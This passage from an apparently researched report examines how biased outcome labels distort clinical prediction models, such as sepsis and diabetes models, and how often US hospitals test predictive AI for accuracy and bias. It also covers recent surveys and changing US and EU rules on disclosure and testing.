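Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures than White patients. If each culture were equally likely to find an infection, the records would show about 8% fewer infections in Black patients than if those patients had been tested at the White rate. This gap is much smaller than the 40% in the example above. The bias would be in the opposite direction for heart damage, because Black patients had more troponin tests.

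The study cannot show which group received the right number of tests, since doctors may have overtested White patients. Triage scores may also reflect bias, but the results were similar without matching on them. The matched sample includes only 51% of Black patients' visits in Boston, so the gap could differ for the rest.

Testing gaps also depend on where patients receive care. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* found that Black patients discharged from emergency departments were less likely than White patients to have had tests related to their diagnosis. The gap was smaller for patients kept for observation and absent for inpatients. Labels for inpatients may therefore be more comparable between these groups, but a model for emergency patients must also work for those who are sent home.

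Sparse records can make the problem even harder to detect. Patients who rarely see a doctor have few recorded illnesses, which lowers their predicted risk, and few opportunities for a diagnosis, which lowers their recorded outcome rate. The two errors match, so the model appears well calibrated.

### Blood tests for everyone

One way to check a recorded outcome is to test everyone, whether or not a doctor sees a reason to. UK Biobank did this when it enrolled volunteers between 2006 and 2010. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the blood results of 186,449 participants with their medical records. They also trained models to choose which undiagnosed participants to test, using either recorded diagnoses or the blood results as the outcome.

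| | Diabetes | Chronic kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results in the disease range with no record of the condition | 19% | 32% | 62% |
| Share of these recorded within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |
| Shortfall in cases found after training on recorded diagnoses | 26% | 23% | 29% |

The last row assumes that doctors test the 10% of participants with the highest scores. For anaemia, they would need 15 tests to find one case with the model trained on diagnoses, 11 with the model trained on blood results and 33 if they tested people at random.

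The type of label also changed which groups benefited. Among non-white participants, the diabetes model trained on diagnoses found 32% of the unrecorded cases, and the one trained on blood results found 89%. Among white participants, the share did not change. However, the second model found more cases by selecting 74% of all non-white participants without a record, of whom only about 3% had a result in the diabetes range. Part of the difference may come from the test, which measures HbA1c. This marker can be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

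Disadvantaged groups sometimes had more complete records. Doctors recorded anaemia within five years more often in non-white than in white participants (by 14 percentage points) and in the most deprived fifth than in the least deprived (by 11 points). The severity of the anaemia did not explain these differences. An auditor therefore cannot assume the direction of label bias.

Jeong and colleagues also showed that a biased outcome can lead a hospital to choose the wrong model. They compared an anaemia model trained on blood results with one trained on diagnoses in the following five years. The model trained on blood results had an AUROC 0.08 higher for detecting anaemia at enrolment but 0.06 lower for predicting later diagnoses. A hospital that tested the models on later diagnoses would choose the one that is worse at finding people who already have anaemia.

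A result in the disease range does not always justify a diagnosis. Among 452 participants whose anaemia was still unrecorded at a repeat visit, only 26% still had low haemoglobin, and doctors may reasonably decide that a borderline value needs no diagnosis. But the shortfall from training on diagnoses grew when the researchers counted only more severe results, reaching 48% for haemoglobin below 11 g/dL. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier and less deprived than the general population, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

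### One sepsis model, three definitions

Sepsis has no single confirming test, so researchers define it by combining signs of illness with doctors' actions. Dutta and colleagues evaluated the locally trained Epic model against three definitions on the same 198,494 encounters.

| Definition | Main use | What sets the time of onset | Cases | AUROC | AUROC, Black | AUROC, White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
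| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | Signs of inflammation with organ dysfunction | 2,366 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Sepsis-3 | Research | A culture or antibiotics | 5,832 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | Culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 3,881 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

For the same patients and scores, the AUROC varied by 0.09 across sepsis definitions, more than the difference between Black and White patients under any definition. Hospitals that use different definitions could therefore report different accuracy for the same model on similar patients. The model did best on SEP-1, although Mass General Brigham had trained it on Sepsis-3.

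Sepsis definitions that require cultures or antibiotics miss patients whose doctors never suspected an infection. An alert for such a patient is counted as a false alarm, and the absence of an alert as a correct prediction. Among 135,163 emergency visits that ended without admission, Sepsis-3 identified 374 cases, SEP-1 identified 44 and the Adult Sepsis Event definition identified 6. The Adult Sepsis Event definition requires sustained antibiotic treatment, which patients who go home rarely have on record. If doctors sent patients with early sepsis home more often in one group than in another, this definition would hide most of the difference.

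The AUROC was higher for Black than for White patients under all three definitions. Comparing the definitions would not reveal an error they all share, such as one caused by doctors suspecting infection less often in one group.

Dutta and colleagues also tested whether the model was detecting the doctors' suspicion rather than the illness. They removed predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, and the AUROC barely changed. But when they kept only predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38, which suggests that the remaining patients had a higher sepsis rate. This change in the patient mix may explain part of the fall in AUROC. In an earlier study of version 1, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the analysis included only predictions made before treatment.

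### Selection into the data

Errors can also arise because some patients are missing from the data. Pfohl and colleagues worked out that a model trained on a selected sample remains valid for the whole target population when, among patients with the same inputs, selection does not depend on the outcome. The table applies this condition to the best possible group-aware model.

| Selection depends on | Result in the target population |
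|---|---|
| Patient characteristics or group, if the model receives both | Predictions remain correct in every group |
| The outcome only | Predictions are wrong, but a given score means the same risk in every group |
| The outcome and either group or characteristics | Predictions are wrong, and a given score can mean different risks in different groups |

In one of their simulations, patients with the outcome have an 80% chance of entering the data and other patients have a 40% chance, whichever group they belong to. This doubles the odds of the outcome in the data, so a patient whose true risk is 20% receives a prediction of 33%. In another, patients without the outcome have an 80% chance of entering the data, while those with it have a 50% chance in one group and 25% in the other. A patient whose true risk is 20% then receives a prediction of 14% in the first group and 7% in the second.

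When selection depends only on the outcome, the log-odds correction described earlier restores the predictions if the hospital knows the true base rate. When selection also depends on the group, each group needs its own correction. If selection depends on the outcome and patient characteristics together, one correction per group is not enough. Even when the predictions stay correct, the sample's AUROC may not apply to the whole population, because the spread of risk can differ between the two.

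The condition also matters for a common response to unequal testing, which is to train only on patients who had the test. This works if doctors decide whom to test using information that the model also receives, but not if they respond to something they saw at the bedside that is related to the outcome and missing from the record. Chang and colleagues add that this approach can discard most patients, and that the resulting model would not apply to those without a test.

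### Remedies and their limits

In chart review, clinicians read the full record and judge whether the patient had the disease, which can correct coding errors. According to Dutta and colleagues, comparisons with such reviews show that the Sepsis-3 infection criteria catch more true infections than the Adult Sepsis Event infection criteria but also include more false ones. Review is slow, however, and it cannot recover what nobody observed, so it reveals little about a patient who had a short visit and no tests. In the Mass General Brigham study, the researchers reviewed 35 records to confirm that their queries and definitions worked as intended, but that was too few to estimate how often the definitions miss sepsis in each group.

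Developers can choose an outcome that depends less on access to care, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they predicted chronic conditions rather than costs. Each alternative has its own distortions. Avoidable costs, which they also tested, depend on emergency visits and hospital stays, and these depend on where patients can go for care.

The most direct way to check recorded outcomes is to test a sample of patients regardless of symptoms. The blood results in UK Biobank could be used as a training outcome, either alone or with the recorded diagnoses. Models trained on diagnoses alone found 8% to 20% fewer cases than models trained on both. This approach works only for diseases that a test can identify, and it requires paying for tests that doctors would not otherwise order.

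When nobody can test a sample of patients, a statistical model can estimate how many cases were missed. *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues, 2026) bases this estimate on the stage of kidney disease at diagnosis. If doctors first detect a group's disease at a late stage, they probably missed it earlier.

1. Estimate, for each six-month period, how likely patients are to develop the disease, progress from early to late disease and have a test.
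2. Calculate the probability that each undiagnosed patient would have received a diagnosis if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored reference group.
3. Add diagnoses according to these probabilities and train the prediction model on the result.

In records of 123,460 UK Biobank participants, people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test for kidney disease, and women had 0.69 times the odds of men. In people without diabetes, the observed-to-expected ratio was 1.55 for an ordinary model and 1.01 for the corrected model. But the researchers calculated both ratios from outcomes that their method had filled in, so the 1.01 shows only that the corrected model agrees with the method. The blood tests that Jeong and colleagues used come from the same biobank and could provide a partly independent check.

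The method must also assume that the disease progresses equally fast in every group, because a late diagnosis can result from either rare testing or rapid progression. In simulations where the undertested group's disease progressed faster, the corrected model overestimated that group's risk, with a ratio of 0.90. When the simulated tests missed 5% to 10% of cases, the ratio was 1.20, still better than the uncorrected model's 1.33.

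A sensitivity analysis estimates how large the recording error would have to be to change a conclusion. At Mass General Brigham, 2.1% of Black patients and 3.3% of White patients had sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition. For the true rates to be equal, the records would have to capture sepsis in Black patients only 64% as completely as in White patients. In the matched comparison in Boston, Black patients had 92% as many blood cultures as White patients, and a testing gap that size could explain only a small part of the difference in sepsis rates. But that comparison comes from a different hospital, and doctors can miss sepsis for reasons other than a missing culture.

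## Surveys of whether hospitals and developers check performance by group

University researchers at large health systems conducted most of the audits described so far. The main evidence on whether other hospitals check their models by patient group comes from the information technology supplement to the American Hospital Association's annual survey.

The association sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's computer systems, usually the chief information officer, answer it. Hospitals that use predictive models report whether they have tested all, most, some, few or none of them for accuracy and for bias on data from their own hospital or health system, or answer "don't know". The questionnaire gives sensitivity and specificity as examples of accuracy. Its example for bias is "false positive parity across patients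 from different races, conditions, or other factors", which means an equal false positive rate in each group.

### Testing in 2023 and 2024

Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues published an analysis of the 2023 survey answers in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. Neher and Wolfson cite its estimate that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. According to a University of Minnesota summary, 61% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

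*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) compares two years of a hospital survey conducted for the federal office that certifies health record software, now called ONC. Replies came from 2,547 general hospitals in 2023 (a 58% response rate) and 2,253 in 2024 (51%). The table covers the hospitals that used predictive models within their record system.

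| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or few models for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or few models for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after introduction | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored some or few models after introduction | Not asked | 20% |

In 2023, 73% of hospitals tested at least a few of their models for bias. Excluding hospitals that tested only some or a few of their models lowers the share to 44%, the figure Nong and colleagues reported. In 2024, the share that tested at least a few models was almost the same (74%), but more of these hospitals tested most of their models.

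In 2024, 21% of hospitals answered "don't know" about testing their models for bias, compared with 15% for accuracy. Another 74% had tested at least a few models for bias, so only about 5% said they had tested none. The person who fills in the survey may not be the one who does the testing, since 74% of hospitals said more than one person or committee was responsible for evaluating models.

### Which hospitals test least

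| Type of hospital | Used predictive models, 2024 | Tested all or most for bias, 2023 | Tested all or most for bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 35% | 43% |
| For-profit | 69% | 85% | 83% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 41% | 47% |
| Uses the leading record system, Epic | 90% | 45% | 64% |
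| Uses another record system | 50% | 42% | 45% |

The last two columns are shares of the hospitals that used models. Independent hospitals were the least likely to test, and their rate barely changed between the two years, while the rate in multi-hospital systems rose by 16 percentage points. Multiplying the 2024 columns suggests that about 53% of hospitals in multi-hospital systems used predictive models and tested most of them for bias, compared with about 11% of independent hospitals.

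Part of this gap may come from the wording of the question. A hospital in a multi-hospital system can count a test on the whole system's data as its own, even if the data included few of its patients. Mass General Brigham's evaluation of its sepsis model, for example, covered nine hospitals with very different sepsis rates. A system-wide test can also miss poor performance at a single hospital.

The high figure for for-profit hospitals should be read with similar caution. Only 222 of them answered the question about model use in 2024. If many belong to the same few chains, a decision at one head office could determine the answers of dozens of hospitals.

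Nong and colleagues found that hospitals tested more often if they had built their own models, had high profit margins or belonged to a health system, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. The researchers suggest that hospitals may not test for reasons including cost, a lack of technical skill or financial incentive, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

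Nong argues that hospitals with less money tend to buy ready-made models, which may not suit their patients. These hospitals may most need to test models locally, because they had no influence on the training data. But the survey records only whether hospitals tested their models, not how well the models worked, so it cannot show that patients at these hospitals receive worse predictions.

### The 2025 and 2026 surveys

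Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed replies from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey (response rate 55%) and found that 69% used predictive models. The 2024 figure of 71% is not directly comparable, because it left out hospitals that answered "don't know" and counted only models within the record system. The 2025 figure treats "don't know" as no and includes models outside the record system.

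After adjustment for other characteristics, hospitals in the most deprived fifth of areas were 6 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive models. Critical access hospitals were 8 points less likely.

The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025) included the same question about bias, but Richwine and colleagues did not report how many hospitals tested their models. The most recent national estimate therefore appears to be the 57% from 2024. The American Hospital Association (2026) asked the question again this year and also asked whether hospitals routinely use an early-warning algorithm for sepsis. Researchers could use the two answers to compare testing in hospitals with and without such an algorithm.

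Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, writes that 93% of health systems in an industry survey use AI of some kind, but fewer than half have a dedicated data environment for testing it. A health system without one can still test a model on past records, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many test their AI.

### What a "yes" can mean

A hospital that reports testing for bias may have used a measure that cannot detect the problem. The survey gives equal false positive rates as an example of a measure. At a treatment threshold of 50%, the group-blind model for groups A and B described earlier would pass a test for equal false positive rates even though it overestimates risk in B, while the model with corrected predictions would fail.

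The test may also include too few patients with the outcome. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, Wong and colleagues counted 103,818 visits and stays, but only 30 involved an Asian patient with sepsis. If the model's sensitivity were 60%, the estimate for this group would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. The margin for the group's false positive rate would be only about one point, because 1,170 visits and stays were by Asian patients without sepsis. A hospital could therefore find convincing evidence of equal false positive rates while knowing little about how many sick patients the model misses. Most hospitals have far fewer patients than MetroHealth, so their estimates would usually be even less certain.

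The answers also do not show which models the hospitals tested. The question covers every predictive model, including those for administrative tasks. Among hospitals with predictive models, the share that used them for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024, and the share that used them for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%. Some of the increase in testing may be for administrative models rather than models that affect treatment.

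The survey also has no questions about what the hospital found, which groups it compared, or whether it changed anything afterwards. A hospital that found a large gap and kept using the model would give the same answer as one that found no gap.

About half of the hospitals did not respond. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues weighted the replies to correct for differences in size, ownership, region and other recorded characteristics, but the weights cannot correct for a hospital's interest in the subject. If hospitals that test their models were more likely to reply, the results would be too high. For example, if the hospitals that did not reply in 2024 used models as often as those that did, but tested them for bias half as often, the true share that tested for bias would be about 43% instead of 57%.

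### What developers and researchers report

In 2025, 74% of hospitals with predictive models used at least one from the company that supplied their record system. For these hospitals, the developer's own results are often the first evidence of how well a model works.

Developers' test results can be hard to find. Wong and colleagues report that Epic measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 for version 2 of its sepsis model at three sites, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with the company in February 2025. These figures are for whole sites, so they cannot show whether the model works equally well for different patient groups.

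Researchers who follow TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, should report performance with confidence intervals, including for important patient groups, but they choose the measures and groups. Wong and colleagues followed it without reporting each group's sensitivity, and the Amsterdam cardiology study did not report results by sex or ethnicity. Two studies are too few to show how common such omissions are.

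### What the rules require

Since January 2025, US developers of certified health record software have had to disclose 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include the tool's intended population, training data, validation and performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The developers also had to manage the risks of these tools. A hospital can use the disclosed information to check whether its own patients resemble those in the training data.

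In October 2026, ONC finalised a rule called HTI-5 that removes both requirements. According to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the rule takes effect 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and some parts start on 1 January 2027. The disclosure requirement therefore still applied in early December 2026 but was due to end within weeks.

ONC aims to reduce the burden on developers and hospitals. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the whole rule is projected to save $1.5 billion in compliance costs. ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, but the final rule removes only 14. ONC did not keep the requirement for disclosures about predictive tools.

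The hospital survey could show whether the change matters. It already includes a question about the share of models for which hospitals have development and testing information, so the 2025 and 2026 answers provide a baseline.

Other US rules cover testing by group in less detail. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* lists two that apply to AI. One bars organisations that receive federal funds, including all health care providers and insurers, from discriminating. The other requires developers of AI-enabled medical devices to test safety and effectiveness before sale.

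A 2024 rule applied the ban on discrimination in Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act to tools that support decisions about patient care. It required providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them. This duty depends on a tool's inputs rather than its accuracy, and the rule does not prescribe a test. In January 2025, the Food and Drug Administration recommended in nonbinding draft guidance that device developers report performance by sex, age, race and ethnicity.

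The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, to state how well the system performs for specific groups of people. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026. Under the Act's original timetable, they would apply no earlier than August 2027.

In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, introduced a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant (2026), the certificate's standards cover reducing bias and monitoring safety and performance. Voluntary certificates tend to attract organisations that already do what they require, so they may have little effect on the hospitals that test least.

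*Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) suggests that hospitals use their purchasing power as federal requirements narrow. The article provides sample contract clauses, a checklist for auditing a tool before purchase, and a tiered approach for small and safety-net systems. A large health system can make disclosure a condition of purchase more easily than an independent hospital that buys a single product can.
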